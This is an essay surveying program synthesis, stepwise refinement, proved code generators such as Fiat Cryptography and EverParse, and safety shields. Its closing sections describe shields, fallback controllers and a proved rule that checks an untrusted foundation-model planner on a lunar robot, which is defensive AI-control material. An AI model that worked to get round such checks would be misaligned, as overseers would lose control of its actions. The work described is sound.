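The extra quantifier affects how hard synthesis is in the worst case. Suppose the holes take k bits, the input takes m bits, and a computer can evaluate correct(c, x) quickly. Verifying one filling by trying every input takes 2^m tests, while synthesis by trying every filling on every input takes 2^(k+m). Verification is then coNP-complete, as hard as proving that a SAT problem has no solution. Solar-Lezama and colleagues note that synthesis is Σ₂-complete. Σ₂ lies between NP and PSPACE, at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes in which each level allows one more alternation between "there is" and "for all". Janota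 and Marques-Silva's *Abstraction-Based Algorithm for 2QBF* uses a similar counterexample-guided method to solve general Boolean formulas with two levels of quantifiers.

This gap is smaller than the one for temporal logic and, unlike that one, has not been proved to exist. If P equalled NP, sketches of this kind could be both verified and completed in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists expect completion, which is Σ₂-complete, to be harder than verification. If a polynomial number of calls to a SAT solver were always enough to complete a sketch, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to a low level, which few of them think it does.

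Verification is a special case of synthesis. In the sketching language, a programmer can write the complete expression NOT x AND (x + 1) and declare that it implements the slow loop for marking the lowest 0 bit. There are no holes to fill, so ∃c drops out and only ∀x remains. The compiler then either proves that the two functions agree or finds an input on which they differ. Any tool that can complete every sketch can therefore also verify every program written in the same language, so synthesis can't have a better worst case than verification. Synthesis can still be faster for a particular task if it finds a program that is easier to verify than the one a person would have written.

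### Grammars for whole expressions

Holes with a fixed number of bits allow only finitely many programs. Alur, Bodik and colleagues, in *Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, define a more general problem that also covers many earlier synthesis projects. Its input has three parts:

- a background theory, which fixes the available values and operations, such as integers with addition and comparison;
- a formula φ that the unknown function f must satisfy for all inputs;
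- a grammar, which is a set of rules for building the permitted expressions.

The task is to find an expression e in the grammar such that φ is true for all inputs when e replaces f. The problem is realizable if the grammar contains such an expression.

Alur and colleagues show how the counterexample loop finds the larger of x and y. Their grammar allows addition, subtraction, comparisons, conditionals and the constants 0 and 1. The proposer tries short expressions first:

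| Proposed expression | Counterexample (x, y) | Result | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | (0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| y | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| x + y | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| if x ≤ y then y else x | none | | |

The proposer tried about 200 expressions, but only five reached the verifier because the stored inputs ruled out the rest. The stored inputs also reduce the search because, when two expressions give the same results on all of them, the proposer needs to keep only one for building longer expressions.

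A grammar can also express requirements that the formula φ can't, because φ describes only what the function computes, while the grammar limits how the function computes it. For example, a programmer who wants a fast method for multiplying two-by-two matrices can write a grammar that allows only seven multiplications.

### How narrow a grammar should be

A smaller grammar usually makes the search faster. Alur and colleagues tested three early solvers on 57 tasks based on 20 bit-manipulation problems, most of which came with grammars of different sizes. The narrowest grammars contained only the instructions that the solution needed, so the solver just had to connect them. With the widest grammars, it also had to work out which instructions to use. The choice of grammar affected all three solvers on at least some tasks, although they could sometimes discard the extra possibilities quickly.

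This benefit depends on the proposer. Egolf and colleagues found that GPT-5, a language model, completed 136 of 171 communication protocols when it had to follow a grammar and 149 when it didn't. If a proposer doesn't search through the grammar, the grammar may just be another requirement.

A narrow grammar can also exclude every solution. Suppose the programmer allows only linear expressions of the form ax + by + c. The four counterexamples in the table prove that no such expression always gives the larger of x and y. The input (0, 0) requires c = 0, and the next two require a = 1 and b = 1. The expression must then be x + y, which gives 2 for (1, 1) instead of 1.

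*Exact and Approximate Methods for Proving Unrealizability of Syntax-Guided Synthesis Problems* (2020) presents an algorithm that uses this kind of argument. It collects inputs through the counterexample loop and tries to show that no expression in the grammar is correct on all of them. For a finite set of inputs and a grammar of linear integer arithmetic, an algorithm can always decide whether such an expression exists.

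However, sometimes no finite set of inputs is enough to rule out every wrong candidate. Suppose the grammar contains only constants and the result must be at least as large as the input x, for every integer x. No constant works for every integer, although a large enough one works for any given finite set of inputs. The loop can propose 0, receive the counterexample 1, propose 1, receive 2, and continue forever.

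### What an algorithm can decide

*What's Decidable about Syntax-Guided Synthesis?* (Caulfield, Rabe and colleagues, 2015) studies when an algorithm can always either find a solution or report that the grammar has none. The table gives some of the paper's results. A tree grammar builds each expression from an operator and smaller expressions.

| Background theory | Permitted programs | Decidable? |
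|---|---|---|
| Fixed-size words without concatenation | Any tree grammar | Yes |
| Bit strings with concatenation | Any tree grammar | No |
| Arrays | Any tree grammar | No |
| Functions known only through equations | Any tree grammar | No |
| Linear arithmetic on integers or real numbers | All linear expressions, without conditionals | Yes |

The first case is decidable because there are only finitely many functions. For example, there are 16 with two one-bit inputs and a one-bit output. For each symbol in the grammar, the algorithm lists the functions that the symbol can produce. It combines listed functions according to the rules until nothing new appears, then checks each function that the whole grammar can produce against the specification. The grammar may contain infinitely many expressions, but most of them compute functions that are already listed.

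In the last case, one expression with unknown coefficients covers the whole grammar. With two inputs, f(x, y) is ax + by + c, and the problem is to decide whether some a, b and c make φ hold for all x and y. Known algorithms can decide such problems.

Caulfield and colleagues prove the result for bit strings by starting from a known undecidable problem, which is to determine whether two context-free grammars have a string in common. They encode each letter as a short bit string, so that concatenation builds whole strings. They then define a grammar whose expressions all have the form A = B, where the first grammar produces A and the second produces B. The synthesis task is to find a true expression, which exists exactly when the two grammars share a string. A verifier can easily check any single equation, but there are infinitely many to try and no general limit on how long the first true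 one might be.

Restricting the grammar can therefore make synthesis harder in principle. If a solver may use every operation on fixed-size words, it can build any function, and it only has to check finitely many of them against φ. With a restricted grammar, the solver must also determine which functions the grammar can produce, and no algorithm can always do that when the grammar includes concatenation. Caulfield and colleagues point out that this seems to contradict the usual reason for supplying a grammar.

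In the undecidable cases in the table, checking a given program is still decidable. A tool can therefore list candidates and check each one, as in distributed synthesis, but it may likewise run forever. If it is still running after an hour, the programmer may not know whether to wait longer or write a wider grammar, which usually slows the search.

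## Programs derived by proved steps and by proved generators

A programmer who already knows roughly how to solve a problem can avoid an open-ended search by building the program and its proof together, usually by refinement. The programmer starts with an abstract specification and replaces it, step by step, with more concrete programs. Each step has a proof obligation, a small logical statement that must be true for the step to be correct. The last step produces a program concrete enough for a computer to run.

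The version that goes back to Dijkstra starts from a Hoare triple, written {P} S {Q}. It means that if the precondition P holds before S runs, then S will terminate and the postcondition Q will hold afterwards. *Comparing Correctness-by-Construction with Post-Hoc Verification* (Runge, Thüm and colleagues, 2020) explains that S begins as a placeholder, which the programmer replaces by applying fixed rules that introduce statements such as assignments and loops. Each rule creates smaller triples for the new parts. The programmer can work on one part at a time, because the whole program stays correct as long as every part meets its own pre- and postcondition.

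### Deriving a division program

Suppose a program must divide a by b using only addition, subtraction and comparison. The precondition is that a ≥ 0 and b > 0, and all numbers are integers. The program must find a quotient q and a remainder r such that

a = q·b + r ∧ 0 ≤ r ∧ r < b

The first two conditions are easy to satisfy together, for example with q = 0 and r = a. The third is harder, so the programmer decides to reach it with a loop. The loop keeps the first two conditions true throughout and stops when the third one holds as well. The conditions that stay true are the loop invariant:

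a = q·b + r ∧ 0 ≤ r

The loop has to continue while r ≥ b, and each pass has to bring r closer to b. The obvious way is to subtract b from r. To keep a = q·b + r true, the program must then add 1 to q, so the invariant determines the other half of the loop body. The finished program is

q := 0; r := a; while r ≥ b do (r := r − b; q := q + 1)

Four obligations show that it is correct:

| Part of the program | Proof obligation |
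|---|---|
| Start | a = 0·b + a and 0 ≤ a |
| Loop body | If the invariant and r ≥ b hold, then a = (q + 1)·b + (r − b) and 0 ≤ r − b |
| Termination | Each pass lowers r by b, which is positive, and r never falls below 0 |
| End | The invariant and r < b together give the postcondition |

For a = 17 and b = 5, the pair (q, r) goes from (0, 17) to (1, 12), (2, 7) and (3, 2), where the loop stops.

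If the programmer writes r > b instead of r ≥ b, the first three obligations still hold but the last one fails, because the loop can stop with r equal to b. Dividing 10 by 5 would give quotient 1 and remainder 5. The programmer can trace the failed obligation directly to the loop condition.

Refinement requires the same invariant and the same four proofs as writing this program first and verifying it afterwards. Its advantage is that the programmer finds the invariant while the program can still change to suit it. Both methods also avoid the growth in cases that affects model checking. The four proofs cover integers of any size, whereas a checker that tried every pair of 64-bit inputs would have to examine 2^128 cases. However, both methods need a person, or a very good tool, to find the invariant.

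### The B method and Paris Metro line 14

Jean-Raymond Abrial's B method refines data as well as statements. Suppose a train control program must record which sections of track have trains on them. The abstract version can use a set, called occupied, and add section s to it when a train enters s. A more concrete version uses an array, occ, with one bit for each section. A linking invariant connects the two by requiring that occ[t] = 1 exactly when t is in occupied.

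When a train enters section s, the concrete program sets occ[s] to 1. The proof obligation is to show that the linking invariant still holds afterwards. It holds for section s because the bit is now 1 and the section is now in the set, and it holds for every other section because neither the bit nor the membership has changed. Once engineers have proved that every operation preserves the invariant, they can work with the array alone.

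A refinement may also make a choice that the abstract version left open. If the abstract operation assigns a train to any free platform, a refinement can assign it to the free platform with the lowest number. A refinement may only narrow the permitted behaviour. The queue arbiter and the alternating arbiter both refine the same three rules in this way.

A post on the System Safety mailing list, *Scalability of Formal Methods*, describes how engineers using B refine a program step by step until it contains only basic constructs such as IF, WHILE, integers and arrays. One tool generates the proof obligations at every step, and another translates the final version into Ada or C.

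The best-known B project is the driverless line 14 of the Paris Metro, completed in 1998. Matra Transport International built its control system for RATP, the city's transport operator. The figures for models, code and proof obligations come from RATP slides on the website of Atelier B (2001), the project's proof tool. Another post on the mailing list, *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, gives the share of proofs that were interactive, meaning that a person guided the prover, and how much work they took.

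| Safety software for line 14 | Amount |
|---|---|
| B components | 1,150 |
| Lines of B | 115,000 |
| Lines of Ada | 86,000 |
| Proof obligations | 27,800 |
| Obligations that needed interactive proof | 8.1%, or about 2,250 |
| Time for the interactive proofs | 7.1 person-months |

At these rates, engineers completed about fifteen interactive proofs per working day, so most of them must have been short. There was about one obligation for every three lines of Ada. The software had far too many states to list, yet the interactive proofs took a little over half a person-year.

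That figure leaves out the time spent writing the models, which are longer than the code. The 115,000 lines include the concrete versions that became Ada, so they aren't all extra work, but engineers also had to write the abstract versions and the invariants connecting the two. They formalized only the functions relevant to safety. The proofs cover only the B text, not the translation to Ada, the Ada compiler or the hardware. Matra ran the software on a special processor that carries check codes with its data, which helps to detect errors from these sources during execution.

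The B projects in *Scalability of Formal Methods* each needed between 1,400 and 2,200 interactive proofs, or 3.3% to 8.1% of all obligations. If the lower number belongs to the lower percentage, that project had about 42,000 obligations, about 50% more than line 14, but needed fewer interactive proofs. That would be encouraging but not strong evidence that refinement keeps proof effort under control as software grows, because better provers, or engineers who had learned to write models that are easier to prove, could also explain the difference.

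CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) reports that the software was still in service after more than 25 years, and quotes an RATP official who recalled in 1998 that it was "almost perfect the first time". CLEARSY sells Atelier B, so it has a reason to publicize successes. The software's record is good evidence that the method can produce reliable software, but it doesn't show what the same reliability would have cost with another method.

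Praxis, a British company, used a lighter form of correctness by construction to build a certification authority, a system that issues digital certificates, for MULTOS smart cards. Its engineers wrote the specification in Z, a mathematical notation, and the most security-critical code in SPARK, a restricted version of Ada that is easier for tools to analyse. Anthony Hall and Roderick Chapman reported in 2002 that the system had about 100,000 lines of code and that four faults were found in its first year of use. That is a very low rate, 0.04 faults per thousand lines. Runge and colleagues cite Hall and Chapman for the claim that such methods lead to few defects, but nobody built the same system in the ordinary way for comparison, and Praxis employed unusually skilled engineers.

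### A direct comparison with ten students

Runge and colleagues compared refinement with post hoc verification in a controlled experiment. Ten students from a software quality course at TU Braunschweig each wrote one small program with CorC, a tool for stepwise refinement, and another with KeY, which verifies finished Java programs. CorC uses KeY to prove its obligations, so the two tools have the same proving power.

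The two tasks were the division problem above and finding the position of the largest element in an array. The students received the pre- and postconditions and had 30 minutes per task. Each program needed fewer than ten lines. Six students had worked as programmers in industry for at least three years, and all had learned to use both tools in the course.

| Out of ten programs with each tool | KeY | CorC |
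|---|---|---|
| Code had no defects | 8 | 4 |
| Code was incomplete | 0 | 2 |
| Loop invariant and other intermediate conditions had no defects | 2 | 3 |
| Student verified the program | 2 | 3 |

Students wrote correct code more often with KeY, but verified slightly more programs with CorC. Invariants were the main obstacle with both tools. With KeY, no student verified a program at the first attempt, even when the code was correct. Some changed mostly the invariant, while others changed the loop as well. One kept switching between searching the array forwards and backwards. Both versions were correct, but verification failed because the invariant did not record which elements the loop had already examined.

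The students changed their code less with CorC than with KeY. With CorC, some started proving parts of the program before they had finished the rest. Most of them thought CorC was better for avoiding or fixing defects, because a failed proof can be traced to a particular statement. Five would choose CorC for verification and four would choose KeY. Those who chose KeY liked its familiar Java syntax.

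A difference between two and three verified programs is no evidence for either method. The difference in correct code was larger, at eight programs against four. But if the tools were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 17% of the time, even treating the twenty programs as independent. The tasks were also split unevenly, because one group had six students and the other had four. Runge and colleagues attribute the two incomplete programs to trouble with CorC's editor rather than with refinement, and describe their evidence as anecdotal.

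The experiment also could not test the main argument for refinement, that it makes large programs easier to verify, because a ten-line program has few places to look when a proof fails. The students did not have to write the pre- and postconditions, so the results leave out much of the work that synthesis and refinement may shift onto people. The results do show that invariants, which are intermediate specifications, can be harder to write than the code.

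Runge's later slides, *CbC through Successive Levels of Correctness Guarantees* (2023), conclude that the method is a good way to create correct programs but "has entry threshold". He wants to lower this threshold with better error messages, test cases and counterexamples. *X-by-Construction Meets AI* (ter Beek, Cleophas and colleagues, 2025) introduces a collection of work that includes an analysis of where AI tools could help CorC users, for instance by selecting the next refinement rule.

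Researchers have also begun to apply refinement to language models. According to *P$^{3}$* (2026), a model that writes verified code often settles on a program before working on the proof. The paper proposes that the model plan both together in Lean 4, a programming language and proof assistant, so that their structures match before it writes either in full. *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement* (2026) applies stepwise refinement to hardware design. Such work may show whether refinement helps language models, but its benefit to people would have to be studied separately.

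### One proof for every output

Refinement requires new proofs for each new program. A proved generator avoids most of these because its developers prove once that, for every permitted parameter p, the generated program G(p) meets the specification for p. The generator is then a template in the sense used earlier.

A piece of arithmetic shows how one proof can cover many programs. Suppose a program has to reduce a large number x modulo 2^k − c, where c is small. It can split x into a high part h and a low part l, so that x = h·2^k + l, and replace x with h·c + l. The result has the same remainder as x because

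h·2^k + l = h·(2^k − c) + (h·c + l)

For example, 100 = 3·2^5 + 4. Modulo 31, which is 2^5 − 1, the program computes 3·1 + 4 = 7. Modulo 29, which is 2^5 − 3, it computes 3·3 + 4 = 13. Both remainders are correct, and the same line of algebra proves this for every modulus 2^k − c.

### Fiat Cryptography

This kind of arithmetic is essential to elliptic-curve cryptography, which web browsers use to agree on secret keys. A common curve, Curve25519, uses numbers modulo 2^255 − 19. These are too long for a processor's registers, so programs split them into smaller pieces called limbs. Experts have usually written the steps by hand for each modulus and type of processor.

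Such code is hard to get right. *Simple High-Level Code For Cryptographic Arithmetic* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2019) lists 26 bugs in it. One was a single wrong variable among 16,184 repetitive lines. A random test had at most about a one in 54 million chance of triggering another of the bugs, so ordinary testing would almost certainly have missed it.

Verifying each program separately also repeats a lot of work. Erbsen and colleagues point to an earlier project in which multiplication modulo 2^255 − 19 needed 27 times as many assertions as multiplication modulo 2^127 − 1. Both programs used the same algorithm, and the same argument should have been enough for both.

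Their own system, Fiat Cryptography, starts with a general algorithm for numbers with any list of limbs. They prove it correct in Coq, a proof assistant now called Rocq, without having to consider the size of a processor's registers. The general algorithm would be slow to run directly, because it would spend much of its time handling lists, so the system turns it into fast code in three stages:

1. Partial evaluation carries out in advance every part of the computation that depends only on known values. If each number has three limbs, for example, general addition becomes three separate additions, n₁ = a₁ + b₁, n₂ = a₂ + b₂ and n₃ = a₃ + b₃, with no list or loop.
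2. Range analysis works out how large each intermediate value can become and chooses a variable size for it. If a₁ and b₁ can each be as large as 2^31, their sum can reach 2^32, which is just too large for a 32-bit variable, so n₁ gets 64 bits. If b₂ can't exceed 2^30, 32 bits are enough for n₂.
3. A printer writes the result as C code.

Coq checks the partial evaluation, and the range analysis is proved correct for every program it may receive. The printer is simple but has no proof.

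Erbsen and colleagues generated code for 80 prime moduli mentioned on a cryptography mailing list, using a script of fewer than 300 lines to choose the parameters. The code ran between 1.25 and 10 times as fast as programs based on GMP, a general library for large numbers. Generation took from less than a minute to a whole night. The templates cover all these primes in theory, but for some larger ones at least one of the system's two reduction methods ran out of time or memory, and for two primes neither method produced 64-bit code.

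Google adopted the code in BoringSSL, the cryptography library in Chrome and Android. Erbsen and colleagues estimated that about half of the secure connections opened by web browsers worldwide used it. BoringSSL's developers later generated a new version of the Curve25519 code without consulting the researchers, and combined it with handwritten lookup tables. The result was more than twice as fast as the old code. The developers also generated a 32-bit version for P-256, another common curve, which they had never considered worth writing by hand. These examples suggest that each additional use of the template takes very little work.

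### What the cryptographic proof leaves out

The guarantee for Fiat Cryptography depends on Coq, the printer and the C compiler. When Erbsen and colleagues first ran their P-256 code, it gave wrong results because gcc 7.1.1 had miscompiled it, and clang 4.0 crashed. Later versions of both compilers handled the code correctly, but a proof about C code does not protect against such errors.

Developers also change generated code. BoringSSL's developers edited some of the files in its *Fiat Cryptography* directory by hand so that additions with carry would work on different platforms, according to the directory's notes. The directory also contains assembly code from CryptOpt, a program that searches for faster versions of the generated routines. Developers edited this code too, then ran a validator to check that it still computes the right function. This is post hoc verification, but it is easier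 than usual because the validator only has to compare two short, similar programs without loops.

Other researchers have extended the template. *Formalization of security* (2026) lists an extension to field inversion, which finds the number whose product with a given number is 1, and a small server whose proof covers the whole system.

Some related code is still written by hand. BoringSSL also needs an extended GCD algorithm, which finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers and the coefficients that produce it. *GCD* (2026) reports that the library uses a handwritten C version. Fiat Cryptography contains a proved version of the same algorithm, but no proof connects it to the C code, so a later change to that code could introduce an unnoticed error.

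Microsoft has instead verified existing code in parts of its library SymCrypt. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) covers proofs for SymCrypt's implementations of ML-KEM, a key-agreement method that should resist quantum computers, and SHA-3, a standard hash function. The two algorithms have little in common, so a single arithmetic template would not cover both.

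### EverParse

Generators are also a good fit for parsers, which check whether incoming bytes have the right format before the rest of a program uses them. Operating systems need hundreds of these checks, and one missing check can let an attacker take control. *Hardening Attack Surfaces with Formally Proven Binary Format Parsers* (Swamy, Ramananandro and colleagues, 2022) presents EverParse3D, which extends the earlier EverParse system and generates parsers in C from descriptions of message formats.

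The programmer describes a format in a language called 3D. For example, a message might consist of two 32-bit numbers, fst and snd, where fst must not exceed snd. In 3D, this is

struct { UINT32 fst; UINT32 snd { fst <= snd }; }

EverParse3D builds the parser from small verified parts. One part reads a 32-bit number, another runs two parsers in sequence, and another rejects values that break a condition. The developers proved each part correct once. They also proved that every well-formed format description yields a parser that accepts only input in that format. Partial evaluation then combines the parts into ordinary C functions.

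The proof also shows that the generated parser never reads the same byte twice, so it works with a single consistent version of the message. This matters when a virtual machine shares memory with the computer that hosts it, because a malicious virtual machine could change a message after the host has checked it but before the host uses it.

Each new description still needs a small check. Suppose the programmer writes snd − fst >= n to require that snd be at least n greater than fst. If fst is larger than snd, the subtraction falls below zero, which an unsigned number cannot represent. The tool rejects this description until the programmer adds the condition fst <= snd before the subtraction. An automatic prover does these checks, so the programmer usually doesn't have to write a proof.

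Microsoft uses the generated parsers in the part of the Windows kernel that passes network messages between virtual machines and their host, where they replaced handwritten code for nearly 100 kinds of message. The programmers wrote 5,026 lines of 3D, from which the tool produced about 23,000 lines of C in 82 seconds. The line 14 project, by contrast, had more lines of B than of Ada. Generated C can be wordy, so the ratio of C to 3D overstates the reduction in writing, but a 3D programmer clearly writes far less than somebody who supplies both a program and its refinement proof.

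Generation time also grew slowly with the length of the description:

| Protocol | Lines of 3D | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| VXLAN | 24 | 4.9 |
| TCP | 279 | 11.1 |
| NvspFormats | 947 | 12.8 |
| NDIS | 1,385 | 17.2 |

NDIS has a description 58 times as long as VXLAN's, but its verification took only 3.5 times as long. This is the clearest case so far in which more complicated outputs don't make verification take much longer. The result depends on the restricted language, 3D, which describes formats with no recursive structures and whose verified parts correspond closely to the ways a format can combine fields.

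Microsoft set strict conditions for releasing the parsers, including a limit of 2% on extra processing time. A separate team reviewed and tested them for security and found no bugs in the parsing code. Some of the team's test programs, which send malformed messages to look for crashes, stopped being useful because the parsers rejected nearly all of the messages.

As with Fiat Cryptography, the guarantee depends on tools that have not been proved correct, including the type checker for F* (the language of the proofs), the automatic prover Z3, the translator from F* to C, and the program that reads 3D descriptions. The proof does not cover the C compiler either. Users can also write actions, which are short pieces of code that run during parsing, for example to copy a field. The developers prove that actions use memory safely, but not that they copy the right field. A correct parser also does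 not guarantee that the rest of the network component handles valid messages correctly.

Much of the remaining work is finding out what the format is. Some of the Windows protocols had a long history and, according to Swamy and colleagues, required careful "specification engineering and discovery". Ramananandro, one of the developers, explains that experts still have to learn the format, write the description and connect the parser to existing code. The project's publication list, *EverParse*, includes a 2025 paper on using AI to help generate parsers, which could reduce part of this work.

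### When a template pays for itself

A simple calculation shows how many uses a template needs. Suppose it costs T days to build and prove, and s days each time somebody uses it. Verifying a separately built system costs v days. For N systems, the template costs T + N·s, and separate verification costs N·v. The two are equal when

N = T / (v − s)

With T = 100, v = 5 and s = 1, the template breaks even after 100 / (5 − 1) = 25 uses. These illustrative numbers don't come from any of the projects above. The calculation leaves out the work of writing the separate programs, which a template also saves, and of maintaining the template.

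| Change to the example | Uses needed to break even |
|---|---|
| No change | 25 |
| Separate verification costs 21 days | 5 |
| Separate verification costs 2 days | 100 |
| Each use of the template costs 3 days | 50 |
| The template costs 200 days to build | 50 |

A template is therefore most valuable when systems become harder to verify but no harder to describe. For example, the multiplication proofs needed 27 times as many assertions for a larger modulus, whereas a Fiat Cryptography user only has to change the parameters. Better automatic provers weaken the case for a template by making separate verification easier. If v falls to s or below, the template never saves enough effort to make up for building it.

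The result also changes if some tasks don't fit the template. Let f be the fraction of tasks that fall outside it and need separate verification anyway. Only the other tasks save anything, so the break-even point becomes

N = T / ((1 − f)·(v − s))

In practice, people may also spend time trying to make a task fit before they give up. If each such attempt wastes w days, the divisor becomes (1 − f)·(v − s) − f·w. With the original numbers, the total number of tasks needed is:

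| Tasks outside the template | No wasted time | Two days wasted on each |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 25 | 25 |
| 20% | 32 | 36 |
| 50% | 50 | 100 |
| 80% | 125 | never |

If each failed attempt wastes two days, the template saves no time overall once two thirds of the tasks fall outside it, however many tasks there are. Its developers can try to extend it, but an extension that takes 40 days would need to cover ten more tasks to break even. The same calculation applies whether the template produces programs or plans. A wider template may also need more parameters and longer checks, which would raise s for every user.

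The nearly 100 message formats in Windows would be well past the break-even point in this example, but BoringSSL's two curves would fall far short of it, even counting the separate versions for different processors. Yet Erbsen and colleagues argue that their approach is worth considering even for a single configuration, because the general algorithm is simpler to understand and prove than the optimized code. T may then be little more than v, or even less, and the template could break even on its first or second use.

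## Plans assembled from verified parts

The templates for cryptography and message formats each produce one kind of program. Engineers can cover a wider range of tasks by proving each step in a library correct and letting a planner combine the steps. The planner can be a person, a search program or a language model. Nobody has to verify the planner, as long as every plan it can submit inherits a guarantee from the steps.

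Each step has a contract that states what must be true before the step runs and what is guaranteed to be true afterwards. If the contracts {P} S {Q} and {Q′} T {R} hold, and Q implies Q′, then {P} S; T {R} holds for the two steps in sequence.

Suppose a hospital robot takes blood samples from a ward to a laboratory:

| Step | Requires | Promises |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Robot at the ward, tray empty | Robot at the ward, sample on the tray |
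| Drive | Robot at the ward, sample on the tray | Robot at the lab, sample on the tray |
| Unload | Robot at the lab, sample on the tray | Robot at the lab, tray empty, sample delivered |

A program checks the plan Load, Drive, Unload by confirming that Load guarantees what Drive requires and that Drive guarantees what Unload requires. If the robot starts at the ward with an empty tray, the sample will therefore reach the lab. The plan Load, Unload fails because the robot is still at the ward when Unload begins. The program doesn't need to check how Drive steers around people in the corridor, because the proof of Drive already covers that.

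Checking a plan assembled from verified steps takes very little computation. A library of 20 steps allows 20^10, or about 10 trillion, sequences of ten steps, but only 400 ordered pairs. Engineers can compare every pair in advance, so to check a ten-step plan, a planner only has to look up nine results, one for each pair of consecutive steps.

The lookup is enough only if each promise covers everything the next step needs. Suppose Unload also requires a nurse's signature, which the robot collects during Load. Drive's promise then has to include leaving the signature unchanged, or the checker has to carry facts forward from earlier steps. Either way, the checker needs only one pass through the plan.

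### A limit that no contract mentions

Another step, Return, requires the robot to be at the lab with an empty tray and guarantees that it will end up back at the ward. Drive and Return can each use up to 60% of the battery. The engineers proved both steps correct assuming a full battery at the start, but neither contract states this assumption. The plan Load, Drive, Unload, Return therefore passes every comparison, but in the worst case the robot runs out of power two thirds of the way back.

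The composition rule is still valid, but one of its premises was false. Return brings the robot back only if enough charge is left, and its contract omits this condition. To repair the library, the engineers can add the battery charge b, as a percentage, to the contracts. Drive and Return then each require b ≥ 60 and guarantee that they use at most 60 percentage points. After Drive, the checker can prove only that b ≥ 40, so it rejects Return until the planner inserts a step that recharges the battery.

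The repair affects the whole library. Load and Unload also need a line about the battery, because otherwise the checker can't rule out that they drain it. Every part needs a similar line for each other shared quantity, such as time, money or space in a corridor. The checker also adds up worst cases, so it will reject a round trip that would almost always succeed if each trip normally uses 25% of the battery.

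The biggest problem is that comparing contracts can't reveal a quantity missing from them, so somebody has to know that the battery matters. Adding a step takes one new proof, but discovering a new shared limit can mean revising every contract in the library.

### Robot missions from GR(1)

Robotics researchers have combined verified steps with synthesis since the 2000s. In 2009, Hadas Kress-Gazit, Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas published a method that divides a robot's map into regions and describes its mission in GR(1). For example, the robot may have to keep visiting two rooms and leave the building if it senses smoke. The GR(1) solver treats the sensor readings as the environment's moves and produces a strategy for moving between regions. Each move between neighbouring regions is carried out by a continuous controller with a proof that it drives the robot across their shared border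 without entering any other region.

TuLiP, a toolbox that researchers at the California Institute of Technology published in 2011, can also compute the regions from equations for the robot's motion. For example, suppose a one-dimensional track consists of cells one metre long. In each step, the robot can move up to 0.7 metres, and its wheels may slip by up to 0.1 metres in either direction. The designer wants the abstract model to include a move from the first cell to the second.

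A robot that starts at 0.4 metres or beyond can make this move, because even with the worst slip it advances at least 0.6 metres. A robot closer to the start may fall short, so the tool has to split the first cell at 0.4 metres. From the first part, the robot can always reach the second part in one step by aiming for 0.7 metres, and from the second part it can always reach the next cell.

Such splits make the model larger. If a tool divides each dimension into ten pieces, a robot with three coordinates and three speeds has a million states before any are added for the mission. Both the geometry and the specification therefore contribute to state explosion.

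The proof covers the abstract model, and the real robot may behave differently. If the wheels slip by 0.2 metres on a wet floor, a robot that starts at 0.4 metres can end up at 0.9 metres, still in the first cell, but the strategy then gives commands for a robot in the second cell. Kress-Gazit and her colleagues also modelled the robot as a point that can move in any direction, whereas a car-like robot can't move sideways.

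The designer can protect against wet floors by allowing for more slip in the model. This makes the guarantee more likely to hold in practice, but allowing too much slip can make the mission unrealizable. If the model allows 0.7 metres, the slip can cancel every move the robot makes, and no strategy can guarantee any progress.

### Shields and fallback controllers

Designers can also let an unverified planner plan the mission and synthesize only a shield, a component that checks each action before the machine carries it out and blocks or replaces any action after which safety could no longer be guaranteed. Roderick Bloem, Bettina Könighofer and colleagues introduced shields in 2015, and Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues applied them to reinforcement learning in 2018.

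To build a shield, a solver finds the set of positions from which the system can stay safe forever:

W = νZ. safe ∧ force[Z]

This needs one loop of deletions, whereas GR(1) needs three nested loops. For the hospital robot, let b be the battery charge in units and d the number of steps to the charger. Every step uses one unit, even if the robot waits. The solver first deletes the unsafe positions, where the battery is empty and the robot is away from the charger. It then deletes those with one unit left and at least two steps to the charger, then those with two units and at least three steps, and so on. The positions that remain are those with b ≥ d.

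When the robot has six units of battery left and is four steps from the charger, the planner may send it one step further away. The robot then has five units left and is five steps from the charger, so the shield blocks every action except moving back. This rule accounts for the shared battery whatever plan the robot is following, which the original contracts did not.

The work of building a shield depends on the world model (the mathematical description of how actions change the surroundings) and the safety rule, but not on the planner. A company can replace its planner with a much more capable one and keep the same shield, with no new proof. This is a strong argument that the work of verification doesn't have to grow with the capability of the system it protects. However, a rule that only excludes bad actions can't make the planner finish its task. For example, a robot that never leaves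 its charger also satisfies the shield.

If the full set W is too large to compute, a verified fallback controller can take its place. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2025 defence of that research programme, describes a version called black-box simplex. An advanced controller normally runs the system. Before each action by the advanced controller, the system checks whether a simpler, more conservative controller could still recover afterwards. If not, the simpler controller takes over while recovery is still possible. The check only has to look a few steps ahead.

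The hospital robot's fallback could be to drive straight to the charger, which gives the same rule, b ≥ d. A worse fallback, such as a longer route, would make the check block more of the planner's actions.

### An untrusted planner on the Moon

*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a related design for robots that maintain a lunar base. A foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model) proposes the steps of a repair, and a proved rule determines which ones the robot may carry out. Unlike a shield, the rule didn't come from a synthesis tool.

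In one mission, a power unit has failed because of a faulty module. The inventory lists a spare, but it is unusable. The only working modules are in a neighbouring unit that is switched on, and removing one permanently damages its connector. The robot needs approval from Earth to do this, which takes about five minutes, and Earth will soon set below the horizon.

Under the rule, the robot may take a reversible action based on the planner's assumptions, because a mistake would only waste time. Before an irreversible action, it must measure or otherwise confirm every precondition. The robot records each fact as true, false or undecided, and it can't use the inventory or the planner's output to settle an undecided fact. In this mission, the robot removes the faulty module while it waits for an answer from Earth, and takes the working module only after it has approval.

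Huang and colleagues proved that if the measurements are correct, no irreversible action runs on a false precondition, whatever the planner proposes. In 21,000 simulated trials with correct measurements, the robot took no hazardous action, while a rule that always acted on assumptions led to a hazardous action in 7% of the trials. With their method, the median run took 1.10 times as long as the fastest run on the same mission, compared with 1.50 times for a rule that confirmed every precondition, including those of reversible actions. Checking only the irreversible actions therefore avoided most of the delay.

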